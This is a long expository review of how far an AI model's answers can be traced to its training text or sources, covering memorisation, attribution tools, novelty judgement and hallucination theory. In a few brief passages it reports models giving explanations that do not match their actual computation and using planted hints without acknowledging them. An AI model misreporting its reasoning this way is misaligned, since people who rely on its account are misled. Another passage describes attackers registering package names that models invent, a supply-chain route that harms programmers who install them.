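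How far anyone could trace the idea depends on how it got into the paragraph. If the scholars pasted Smith's article into the prompt, or the model found it through a web search, somebody could in principle check the record. If the idea came from what the model learned in training, there may be no record to check. It may not even have come from Smith, because a model that has learned a great deal about the subject could arrive at the same idea by chance. Earp and colleagues think more prominent sources are more likely to have influenced the model. A model can recite the Bible because the text appears often in its training data, and it has probably learned something from a well-known paper in a small field. Its link to a single obscure article is tenuous.

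The scholars could disclose that they used ChatGPT, and even publish the whole conversation. That would stop them from taking credit for an idea they did not have, but it would not give the credit to Smith.

Taking old content for new can mislead people about what is true, as well as about who deserves the credit, mainly because they miss later corrections. In Earp and colleagues' example, García finds a subtle error in Smith's paper in 1978, and Müller repairs the argument in 1981. Readers who believe that the paragraph is new have no reason to look for either paper, so they may repeat Smith's mistake decades after Müller corrected it.

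4gravitons' *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance*, a post on a physics blog, replies that academic citation has never done what Earp and colleagues want from it. Citations track priority, or who published first, and reviewers will ask an author to cite the first source even if it had no influence on the work. Authors thank the people who did influence them in the acknowledgements, which nobody counts when hiring or promoting. The blog's example is Yang–Mills theory. Wolfgang Pauli seems to have had the idea first and to have done most of the key calculations, but he did not publish because the theory did not appear to describe the real world. The theory is named after Yang and Mills, who did publish, although there is evidence that Yang knew of Pauli's result.

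This is convincing as a description of citation, and it makes part of the problem easier. If Smith was first, the scholars should cite her whether or not the model was trained on her paper, and they can find it by searching the literature without knowing anything about the model's training.

Where an answer came from still matters to anyone deciding what to believe, because a model that agrees with Smith adds support only if its answer does not derive from her paper. Knowing that Smith published first is not enough to tell whether the model's answer derives from her paper. This is mostly not a problem in mathematics, because a valid proof needs no independent confirmation.

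### References, numbers and packages

Readers take a reference to mean that somebody else has done the work and that anyone can look it up. When a model invents one, content that may have no support looks like established knowledge. Gupta and Pruthi cite a 2024 finding that 78–90% of the papers cited by models without a search tool did not exist. Invented references are easy to mistake for real ones because they can combine a plausible author, title and journal. Researchers have responded by connecting models to search tools, so the figure does not apply to a current assistant that looks papers up before citing them.

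Checking that a source exists is not enough, though, because a real source can still be attached to the wrong claim. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of error in *Beyond fabrication*, using papers from an earlier test. In that test, nine AI agents had each written a paper on each of fifteen open research problems, and only 21 of the 135 papers had passed an integrity check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers with the agents' own files. About four in five of the numbers that lacked proper support did appear in those files, but they came from a different experiment, measure or run. Commentators on the earlier test had tended to assume that the agents made up their results.

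A reader of such a paper sees a number from a real measurement, but nobody has measured what the sentence describes. A program that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' stricter program, which also checks whether the surrounding words identify the right source, was correct in 78 of the 85 cases it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and human annotators could trace most of the rest, so a number that fails the check is not necessarily wrong.

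Programmers face a version of the same problem when a model writes code for them. Much software relies on packages, ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry. Spracklen and colleagues, in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), had 16 models from 2024 or earlier write 576,000 code samples and checked every package named in them. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for openly available models.

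The invented package names were also fairly consistent. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came up again in all ten attempts. Programmers who ask again to check may therefore see the same name and take it as confirmation. The consistency also helps attackers, who can register a name that models tend to invent and publish harmful code under it.

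In 2024 the security researcher Bar Lanyado showed that people would install a package that models had wrongly recommended. Models kept telling users to install "huggingface-cli", so he registered that name with an empty package, which was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. The name wasn't entirely invented, because the models had taken it from the command for a real tool, whose package had a different name.

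### Bromide for table salt

In August 2025 the physicians Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk published a case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* about a similar misplacement with much worse results. A 60-year-old man had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He then went to hospital, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre; the normal maximum is 7.3. He recovered and left hospital after three weeks.

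Bromide can replace chloride in some settings because the two are chemically similar. Hot-tub owners, for example, often disinfect the water with bromine products instead of chlorine ones. The physicians suspected that the substitution the man had read about was meant for a purpose such as cleaning. In the body, the similarity is dangerous because the kidneys handle bromide much as they handle chloride and remove it slowly.

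The body also removes bromide slowly, so the harm isn't obvious at first. The amount in the body takes roughly twelve days to fall by half, so someone who eats the same amount every day carries about six daily doses after a week and nearly eighteen after three months. The first dinner salted with bromide would have seemed fine, as a first meal of badly prepared cassava does.

Taking bromide every day had already been tried and rejected. Doctors prescribed bromide as a sedative from the nineteenth century onwards, and the resulting poisoning, called bromism, was once a familiar cause of psychiatric admissions. American regulators removed bromide from medicines between 1975 and 1989. But a statement that bromide can replace chloride leaves out this history unless somebody adds what the replacement is for.

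The physicians could not see the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they did not know what he had asked or what the reply said. From the dates, they guessed that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes it plausible that the man received a similar answer, but does not prove it. If the reply he saw was about cleaning, then he himself applied the substitution to food.

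## What a search of the training text can show

Suppose a researcher has both of the cook's cassava answers, the customary method and the quicker one, and a copy of everything the model learned from. A search might find the customary method many times and the quicker one never. That would not settle whether the first answer was inherited and the second is new, because most search tools compare wording, which can mislead about either answer.

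### Matching an answer word for word

In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that runs such a search while the user waits. It works on OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training text anyone can download. The training text of the largest model the tool supported at first contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

Scanning so much text for every answer would take far too long, so the researchers built an index in advance. It sorts every position in the training text by the tokens that follow, much as a dictionary sorts words by their letters. Finding a phrase then means halving the list about 42 times, because 2<sup>42</sup> is roughly 4.4 trillion. The search has five steps:

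1. From each position in the answer, the program finds the longest run of tokens that occurs word for word in the training text. It drops any run that lies inside a longer one, and no run may continue past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps only the rarest runs, one for every twenty tokens of the answer. To measure rarity, it multiplies together the frequencies of a run's tokens.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, choosing at random if there are more.
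4. It merges overlapping runs, and snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and answer.

A run of words can be rare because it is long or because its words are unusual. If three words each make up a millionth of the text, the product of their frequencies is 10<sup>−18</sup>. For seven words that each make up a two-hundredth, the product is about 8 × 10<sup>−17</sup>, so the three-word run ranks as rarer. The second step may therefore remove everyday advice in everyday words.

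On 98 test conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took about four and a half seconds. In one example, the model stated that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool showed web pages containing the same words. A reader could open the original page and judge its reliability. Liu and colleagues warn that a retrieved document is neither a cause of the answer nor a citation supporting it.

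In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) rebuilt the procedure as SimpleTrace, which checks answers in large batches and ran about 19 times faster in their comparison. In a test on 360 passages from the training text, it found the exact wording every time and the original document for 357. The other three passages each occurred in more than ten documents, so SimpleTrace did not retrieve the original.

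Their index for OLMo 3, a newer model in the family, takes up 52 terabytes and took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build. The larger obstacle is that most developers, including those of the leading commercial models, do not publish their training text. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), which compares new word sequences with human judgements of creativity, limits its main study to models with known training text because new sequences cannot be counted accurately for other models. If the cook used a commercial assistant, only its developer could run the search.

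### How much models copy

The early measurements concern models that are now old. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) introduced a set of tests called RAVEN and used it to compare text from GPT-2 and three smaller models with human writing of the same kind. The models' text was less novel over short stretches, and the human text contained 1.4 to 3.3 times as many word pairs that were absent from the training text. Sequences of seven words or more were almost always new, and the models produced more new ones than people did.

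GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words. Repetition in the training text probably explains much of the long copying. The three smaller models all produced the same 100-word passage about a rowing competition, which occurs 56 times in their training text.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, proposed a score called the Creativity Index. They calculated the share of a text's words that are not part of any run of *L* or more words found in a collection of 900 million web documents, then added up these shares over a range of values of *L*. Professional authors and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on average than models of the time, such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. The gap was 31% for poems, 52% for novels and 115% for speeches. When close paraphrases also counted as matches, the gap for novels grew to 102.5%.

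The index measures phrasing, so a plainly worded account of a real discovery could score badly. The web collection was also only a substitute for the models' own training text.

Barmina and colleagues give more recent figures, measured against the full training text. They tested OLMo 3 32B, released in late 2025, and two smaller models, one of them trained further on Danish text. For each kind of input, they collected 10,000 outputs and counted those that shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training text. The ranges below cover the different pairs of model and text collection.

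| What the model received | Outputs with a shared run of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence from a source close to the training text | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No text at all | 1.9–41.4% |

The 41.4% figure is for OLMo 3. When the researchers inspected 100 of its long matches, 72 were code or coding exercises. These models had not been through post-training, so the figures may not hold for chatbots. If they roughly hold, long copied runs will be rare in replies to ordinary requests, and most of the matches a search finds will be short.

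### Matches that do not show inheritance

Short runs often match by coincidence. Barmina and colleagues used prompts that did not appear in full in the training text, but these still contained matching runs averaging 6.5 to 8 tokens. For OLMo 3, they discarded 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers because the training text contained them in full. Some of these matches may have come from copies of the volunteers' collection in the training text.

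*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model reproduces text it has never seen. Extraction means getting a model to output text it memorised in training. The researchers took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training text and 5,000 from entries dated after that text ended. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the passage word for word.

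Over the next ten tokens, the model matched 7.54% of the passages it had seen and about 1.8% of those it had not, so good guessing could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction. Over the next 50 tokens, it matched 0.74% of the seen passages and one of the 5,000 supposedly unseen ones, which turned out to be in the training text. A 50-token match is therefore good evidence that the model learned the text, while a ten-token match by itself is weak evidence.

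How researchers prompt a model also matters. Cooper and colleagues tried a published method for finding prompts that make a model produce a chosen sentence. It made Llama 2 produce a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which the method's inventors had taken as evidence of memorisation. It worked equally well on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

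Even when a search finds a long match, the matching document may not be the source of the model's text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 33.6 billion tokens. One of their larger models, with 1.6 billion weights, could reproduce the second half of 151,598 sequences of 50 tokens when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training text and trained a new model on the rest, which still completed up to 40% of them word for word. When Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* with an OLMo 2 model of 1.5 billion weights, the figure was 74.4%.

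The researchers then searched the training text for a random sample of the surviving sequences and found near-copies of every one. When they deleted any stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, only about 1% survived, and those were increasingly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case that required a creative leap. Most of the 40% was probably still inherited, but from near-copies that an exact search would have missed.

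Cooper and colleagues dispute the conclusion, which some have drawn from this work, that word-for-word reproduction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. They argue that a model that has seen a near-copy has in effect seen the text. This seems right, but it doesn't show which document an answer came from, or whether the documents agree because some were copied from others.

A new combination can also consist entirely of passages that appear in the training text. For example, a tool like OLMoTrace could highlight every sentence of a recipe that combines soaking and drying instructions from different regions.

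### Inheritance that leaves no match

An exact search can miss inherited consensus in several ways, the simplest of which is paraphrase. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search over more than a trillion tokens that also finds inexact matches, such as phrases with a word replaced, added or removed. This helps less when a model reorganises a whole paragraph. Translation is harder still to detect. If the best accounts of a cassava method are in French or Portuguese, an English answer based on them may share no phrase with them.

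An idea can also be spread over several documents. A model might tell a cook in the cold highlands to soak the roots for longer after learning about soaking from one text, fermentation from another and the effect of cold from a third. The search would find those three texts but none that gives the advice. The model may have worked it out, or highland cooks may have always done this without anyone recording it in those words.

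Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched by meaning instead of wording. Their software turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The novelty of an output *y* is then its distance from the closest passage *d* in the training text *C*:

novelty(*y*) = min<sub>*d* ∈ *C*</sub> (1 − cos(φ(*y*), φ(*d*)))

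Here φ produces the embedding, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The researchers used this distance to shortlist passages and a finer comparison to score them. Because scores vary with length and subject, they divided each one by the typical score of human-written text on the same task.

Davydov and colleagues applied this measure to the SmolLM models, which have at most 1.7 billion weights and public training text. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, one version replied that it is not harmful. This answer scored 4.88, meaning it was far closer to the training text than a typical reference answer. A version trained further to follow instructions replied that gum can block the digestive system and that it is best not to swallow it. This answer scored only 0.51. By this measure the second answer is newer, but parents have given children that warning for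 generations. The low score shows only that no single passage closely resembled the answer, and the researchers warn against using the scores to claim where a particular text came from.

The studies disagree about what post-training does. Davydov and colleagues found that instruction training made correct answers less similar to the training text, while Lu and colleagues found that training on human ratings lowered the Creativity Index by 30.1%. Both findings could be true, since a model might use more stock phrases while its answers become less similar to any one source passage. The studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing them does not fairly test that explanation.

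A model can memorise text that it almost never repeats, and that text could still affect its answers. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a recent book by the same author for comparison. But within 100,000 attempts, the model would reliably reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word.

### Tracing influence instead of words

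Another approach is to estimate how an answer would change if a particular document had been missing from the training text. Testing this directly would mean training the model again for every document. Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model:

*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*)

*L* is the model's prediction error on a text, *z* is a training document and *z*′ is the answer. Each gradient ∇*L* shows how small changes to the weights would alter that error. The score is high if the weight changes that would help the model predict the document would also help it predict the answer. The Hessian, *H*, corrects for how sensitive the overall error is to different weight changes. Computing it exactly for billions of weights is impossible in practice, so researchers approximate it.

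*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three approximations of influence functions by training small models with and without the sentences that carried a fact or grammatical pattern. The researchers kept the cases in which only the model trained on those sentences learned it, then checked whether the approximations ranked the sentences highly. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences carried the pattern. For facts, the best result was 35%. With models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences named only half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both halves.

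Part of the trouble may be that a model can pick up a fact from scattered hints, in which case there may be no short list of sources to find. When the researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

Checking these scores also takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, reports that verifying them by retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours. Sindlinger and colleagues' largest training text had 5.6 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the size of OLMo 3's.

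Tracing is much easier when the possible sources are in the prompt. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied 45,000 research ideas from ten models. The models wrote most of these ideas after receiving the titles and abstracts of eight papers. The researchers removed one paper at a time from the prompt and measured how much the model's probabilities for the same text changed. They did this separately for each idea's motivation, central claim, approach and plan for testing. In 39.5% of the ideas they traced, the same paper had the strongest effect on all four parts. In 79.3%, the strongest effects came from at most two papers.

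This dependence on one or two papers fits the earlier finding that experts could match many AI research proposals to a few uncredited sources. But the measured influence partly reflects a paper's position in the prompt, regardless of its content. When the researchers shuffled the papers, whichever came first still received 22% to 35% of the total effect, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. Wang and colleagues add that their scores do not establish an idea's scientific origin. The method also leaves out what the model had learned about the subject in training.

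### What a search would have to report

To show that an answer is inherited consensus, a search would have to report how many independent lines support it, whether people acted on it, and what happened when they did, but none of these tools reports any of this.

Exact matching can help somewhat in counting independent accounts. OLMoTrace links most documents from the web to their original pages, so a patient reader could work out who copied whom. But it displays at most ten documents for each matching run of words, so the number shown may be lower than the total. Long exact matches also tend to collect copies and miss independent accounts, which are the better evidence, because two people who separately describe how their villages soak cassava will rarely choose the same fifteen words. A search by meaning could find both copies and independent accounts, but someone would still have to group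 the copies and trace each account to its origin.

Finding out whether people acted on the advice requires reading the documents. An ethnographer's description of a village can show that people there soak cassava for four nights, and a study that measured cyanide in the villagers' flour also reports a result, but a page that only recommends the soaking doesn't show that anyone does it. A language model could probably sort retrieved documents into these types, but it would make mistakes, so somebody would have to check its work.

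For the customary method, a useful report might list 400 passages from six independent lines, three of which describe villages that use the method and one of which includes measurements of the flour (these numbers are invented). For the quicker method, it might list sources for each step but none that combine the steps, and note that one step came from a recipe for the mild variety. Even a perfect report would miss a village that tried the quicker method and abandoned it without leaving a written record.

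## Whether models can tell where their answers come from

Most cooks can't search a model's training text, but they can ask the model whether the quicker cassava method is established or something it has just put together. The reply would be useful if the model can report where its answers come from, or if it can judge whether a method is new, as a well-read reviewer might. If it can do neither, it would still help if the model's confidence dropped whenever an answer went beyond what is well recorded. Researchers have tested all three abilities, though mostly with facts and research ideas instead of recipes.

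### What a source report depends on

A source report is a model's own statement about where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how models produce these reports. They gave four models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?" They told the models to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted what the models had learned. Given "The capital of France is Tokyo", a model answered "Tokyo" and gave "context", meaning the document, as its source. Given a sentence about melting snow, a model answered "Paris" and gave "knowledge".

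The model might produce that label by rereading the document, by checking the answer against what it has learned, or by using something left over from when it answered. To find out, the researchers edited the model's key-value cache. For every token in a conversation, a model stores lists of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses to process later tokens. These numbers also depend on the earlier tokens, so the same question produces different numbers after a sentence about France than after one about snow.

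After a model had answered "Tokyo", the researchers deleted the document's numbers or replaced them with those of an irrelevant fact, then asked for the source. None of the four models changed its report, although they could quote the replacement document. Next, the researchers left the document's numbers alone and changed those for the question and answer. They took two runs that had both produced "Paris", one with a supporting document and one without, and copied the question and answer numbers from one run into the other. Every report then matched the run the numbers came from. A model whose document was only a sentence about snow reported that "Paris" had come from the document.

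So the report depends on a trace that the model left while answering. On the two smaller models, the researchers could also flip nearly all reports by shifting the stored numbers in one particular direction, while random shifts of the same size flipped at most 1.1%. When the researchers made the shift while a model was still answering, the answer itself often changed. Against their instructions, one model switched from the document's answer to the one in its memory in 71% of cases, and the other did so in 51%.

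Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that source reports are generally accurate. They kept only the runs in which the model gave the expected answer and, before any edit, the expected source report, so their 0% and 100% measure the effect of the edits, not how often models get the source right. They also used only one wording of the source question. The trace may record only that a supporting document was present, whether or not the model used it. For example, a model that reads "The capital of France is Paris" reports "context", though it would have answered "Paris" anyway.

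A separate program can also detect whether a model's answer came from a document or from memory. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. On three models of 7 or 8 billion weights, it separated the two sources with a score of up to 0.96 out of 1.

### Who said it first

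In a long conversation, a model also has to keep its own contributions apart from the user's. Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for a person's ability to tell memories of things they perceived from memories of things they imagined. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a standard test of this ability for six openly available models from 2024 and 2025. The researchers either gave the model a pair of words and had it repeat the second, or gave it only the first word and had it make up the second. The model then had to say where the second word had come from.

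When asked immediately, the models recognised all of their own words, which was easy because each word was in the current exchange. In a second experiment, the researchers went through a whole block of word pairs before asking about any of them. The models then recognised only 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the supplied ones, while guessing would have given 50%.

These averages combine trials with and without feedback. Without feedback, the models tended to attribute words to the user, so they were right about 76.3% of the words the user supplied but only 38.5% of their own. When the researchers told them after each reply whether it was correct, the two figures became 56.5% and 56.7%. The average over both kinds of word stayed at about 57%, so the feedback seems to have removed a bias without making the models better at telling the words apart. One model responded to the feedback by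 systematically swapping its answers. After the delay, the models' confidence ratings gave almost no indication of whether a particular judgement was right.

In a kitchen, this kind of error could make a new combination look traditional. A model might propose a quicker method early in a conversation, then an hour later call it the method the cook described. If the cook doesn't remember where it came from, the untested method may seem to come from a person's experience. Newer and larger models may make this mistake less often. In the immediate test, two larger models were better than the smallest at recognising supplied words.

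### Memory covers both kinds of answer

Even a perfectly accurate report of an answer's source would not answer the cook's question. These experiments distinguish between the document and the weights, or between the user and the model, as sources. But inherited consensus and new combinations can each come from either the weights or documents.

| Answer | Where it came from | Restated or newly combined |
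|---|---|---|
| A method that the model copies from a leaflet in the prompt | Document | Restated |
| Steps that the model joins from two leaflets in the prompt | Document | Newly combined |
| The customary soak of several nights, with no document | Weights | Restated |
| The quicker method, with no document | Weights | Newly combined |

For both of the cook's answers, the correct source report would be "knowledge".

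A model that could name the texts it learned from would do better. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, counts 18 studies of whether models can credit the right source without looking anything up, and 73 in which the system retrieves documents and then cites them. Few studies have models check facts from memory alone, and the survey infers that researchers do not yet consider models reliable enough for it. It also describes source-aware training, which teaches a model to link what it reads to an identifier for each document. If that worked at scale, a model might cite one document for a custom and several for a new combination. But it might also cite several for a custom it learned from many accounts, so someone would still have to read the documents to tell which it was.

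Some developers avoid the problem by letting ordinary software assign the labels. *INDRA* (2026) describes a tool for searching the archives of the tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical industries. A script marks every claim that it can't verify in the documents given to the model, so the mark does not depend on the model's own report. The system in *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) labels each claim by its source, which can be the model's weights, a store of documents, a rule of inference or something the user said. It never states an inferred claim as plain fact. This rule is close to what the cook needs, but it covers only inferences that the software makes as a separate step. If the model joins two facts inside its weights, the result gets the same label as a fact it recalled.

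### Explanations learned from people

The cook could also ask the model how it arrived at the quicker method, but its explanation may not match what it did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. One path estimates roughly how large the sum is, while another works out its last digit, which must be 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead describes the method children learn at school, which is to add the last digits, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

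Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do the arithmetic without their guidance. Its explanation is therefore inherited consensus about how people add. The method it describes gives the right answer, but the model didn't use it. Similarly, a model asked about its cassava method might reply "villagers have long done this" because people often explain recipes that way.

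Anthropic says that the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that people need a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. The method can't yet replace a model's own explanation in ordinary use.

Other studies disagree about how much models can report about themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model was more accurate than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that it had some information an observer lacked. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and found that a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other, similar models. They therefore proposed a stricter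 definition of introspection, described in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), under which a self-report counts only if it is more reliable, or takes less effort to obtain, than what an outsider could learn by observation.

Models have also been unreliable at reporting what influenced their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions tests in which researchers planted hints in a prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. If a model doesn't mention a hint it has just read, its failure to mention a recipe from its training text is weak evidence that the text contained no such recipe.

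### Judging whether an idea is new

A model that can't identify the source of its idea might still recognise an old idea, as a reviewer does when reading someone else's paper. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built RINoBench to test this. They collected papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022 and 2023, where reviewers had scored each paper's novelty, and kept those on which the reviewers roughly agreed. This gave them 1,381 research ideas, each with a score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative). The model is given an idea and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, and has to predict the score.

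A follow-up, *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026), tested six commercial models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. It used macro-F1, which measures how well a model finds the ideas that deserve each score without giving that score to others, then averages the results over the five scores. The best model got 17.1 out of 100. Most predictions were 3s and 4s, and the models almost never identified the ideas that deserved a 1 or a 5.

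Given the number of test ideas with each score, picking one of the five scores at random would give a macro-F1 of about 18.5, slightly more than the best model. The models came closer to the right score than random picks would, missing by only 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, but always answering "3" would miss by about 0.86. So the models' scores contained hardly any information about which ideas reviewers had found new.

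Their written reasons were much better, mentioning 65–80% of the points that reviewers had made about what was already known. Schopf and colleagues conclude that models contain more information about novelty than their scores show, and they trained a probe on the internal numbers of nine open models to extract it. The best result was 25.2, which is an improvement but still leaves most ideas with the wrong score. The labels may explain part of the failure, since an idea that was new to a reviewer in 2022 was old by the time these models were trained.

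Models also seem to overrate model-generated ideas. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) built RQ-Bench from 1,434 research questions reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers. They gave models the earlier work that a paper had built on, asked them to propose five research questions, and compared the best of the five with the paper's own question. Model judges rated the generated questions as highly novel and preferred them to the papers' questions, but experts in the field preferred the papers' questions.

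The comparison favours the models, because one of the five generated questions would win five times out of six if all six questions were equally good and no scores tied. But that does not explain why the experts leaned against the generated questions. They found many of these questions narrow, or tied too closely to a single earlier paper. When the researchers asked the model judges specifically about narrowness, the results came closer to the experts' view. The judges could apparently detect narrowness but did not count it against novelty unless asked about it.

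Small changes in wording can also reverse a model's verdict. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge whether an idea was novel, or which of two ideas was more novel. They compared papers that ICLR reviewers had unanimously praised as original with papers whose originality reviewers had disputed, and with ideas written by a 2025 model. One version of the instructions added that reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. This addition could change a judge's verdict on more than half of the pairs and move its accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, occasionally to below chance. The same change helped one judge and hurt another.

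With the standard instructions, these judges had some success on single ideas written by people, scoring between 61 and 81 out of 100, probably in part because the researchers had kept only clear cases. Giving them five abstracts of related work made little difference, with changes ranging from a loss of about two points to a gain of six.

The best results come from turning the question into a series of comparisons. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) break a proposal into its two or three main claims, match each with the most similar claims in a collection of earlier papers, and have a model rate how fully the old claim covers the new one. A stronger model then gives a verdict based on these ratings. The team disguised published papers as 380 new proposals, and the system caught 367 (97%). It wrongly rejected only 1.5% of a separate set of ideas that researchers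 later pursued. It also kept 91 of 100 new proposals into which the team had inserted one old contribution.

For the disguised papers, the collection held the original and at most 19 others, so the system never had to search millions of papers for the right one. As in Gupta and Pruthi's experiment, the models compared texts well once someone gave them the right ones to compare. That would help the cook only if somebody had already found the relevant recipes.

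Reviewers also mean something different by "novel". Sternlicht and colleagues' judges were told not to credit trivial innovation, so a straightforward combination of known methods could be judged not novel. In RINoBench, a score of 3 covers ideas that "combine known approaches in new ways" along with small updates. The quicker cassava method would probably score low on both tests, because soaking, pounding and drying are all familiar. It would be dangerous for a cook to conclude from the low score that people already use the method.

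### Errors and facts that appear once

If a model is less confident when it has little to draw on, the cook could at least be wary of hesitant answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mathematically links a model's errors to its training data. (This is Adam Kalai, not the Gil Kalai who wrote about the Hirsch conjecture.) The result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no pattern can predict.

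Suppose the training text contains *N* statements of people's birthdays, and users ask about people in proportion to how often such statements mention them. The model's developers could use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate what share of the questions will be about people the text never covers. Take *N* + 1 statements in random order and treat the last one as the question. Its subject is missing from the other *N* exactly when that person appears only once in the whole set. Any statement could have been last, so the chance of this is the share of statements whose subject appears once. When *N* is large, removing one statement hardly changes that share, so the developers could estimate it from the training text.

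If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people who appear only once, then about 20% of questions will concern people who do not appear at all. The model can only guess their birthdays, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, so its overall error rate will be at least about 20%. The people who appear once are used only to estimate how many questions the model must guess on, and it may have learned their birthdays perfectly well.

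A model could escape by saying "I don't know". But training on text alone pushes it to state dates about as often as the text does, including for people it has no information about. Kalai and colleagues' full theorem allows for this. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the share of facts seen once, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from being calibrated, meaning from matching the actual frequencies. With a billion statements, the two middle terms each come to about half a percentage point, so a share of 20% still guarantees errors of about 19% for a well-calibrated model. More text may not help much. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier form of the result, notes that in many collections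 a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows.

The guarantee applies to models before post-training. Developers can then teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, so guessing raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 90% sure.

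Chemistry connects cassava recipes, so a model might correctly predict the effect of a method that nobody has written down. The birthday result shows only that errors depend on how much the text covers when facts are arbitrary and no pattern helps, not that new combinations are usually wrong.

### Frequency and filtering

Training rewards a model for predicting the next word. When the text gives advice, the penalty for a bad prediction is the same whether the people who followed that advice thrived or fell ill, and their experience reaches the model only through what they wrote. Confidence learned this way should therefore follow how often a claim appears more closely than its history of being tested and kept or dropped.

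| Content | In the training text | Filtered or tested | Confidence if frequency alone decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soaking bitter cassava for several nights | Often | Yes, by long use | High |
| A popular myth about autism | Often | No | High |
| The wetting method, soon after its invention | Rarely | Yes, by measurement | Low |
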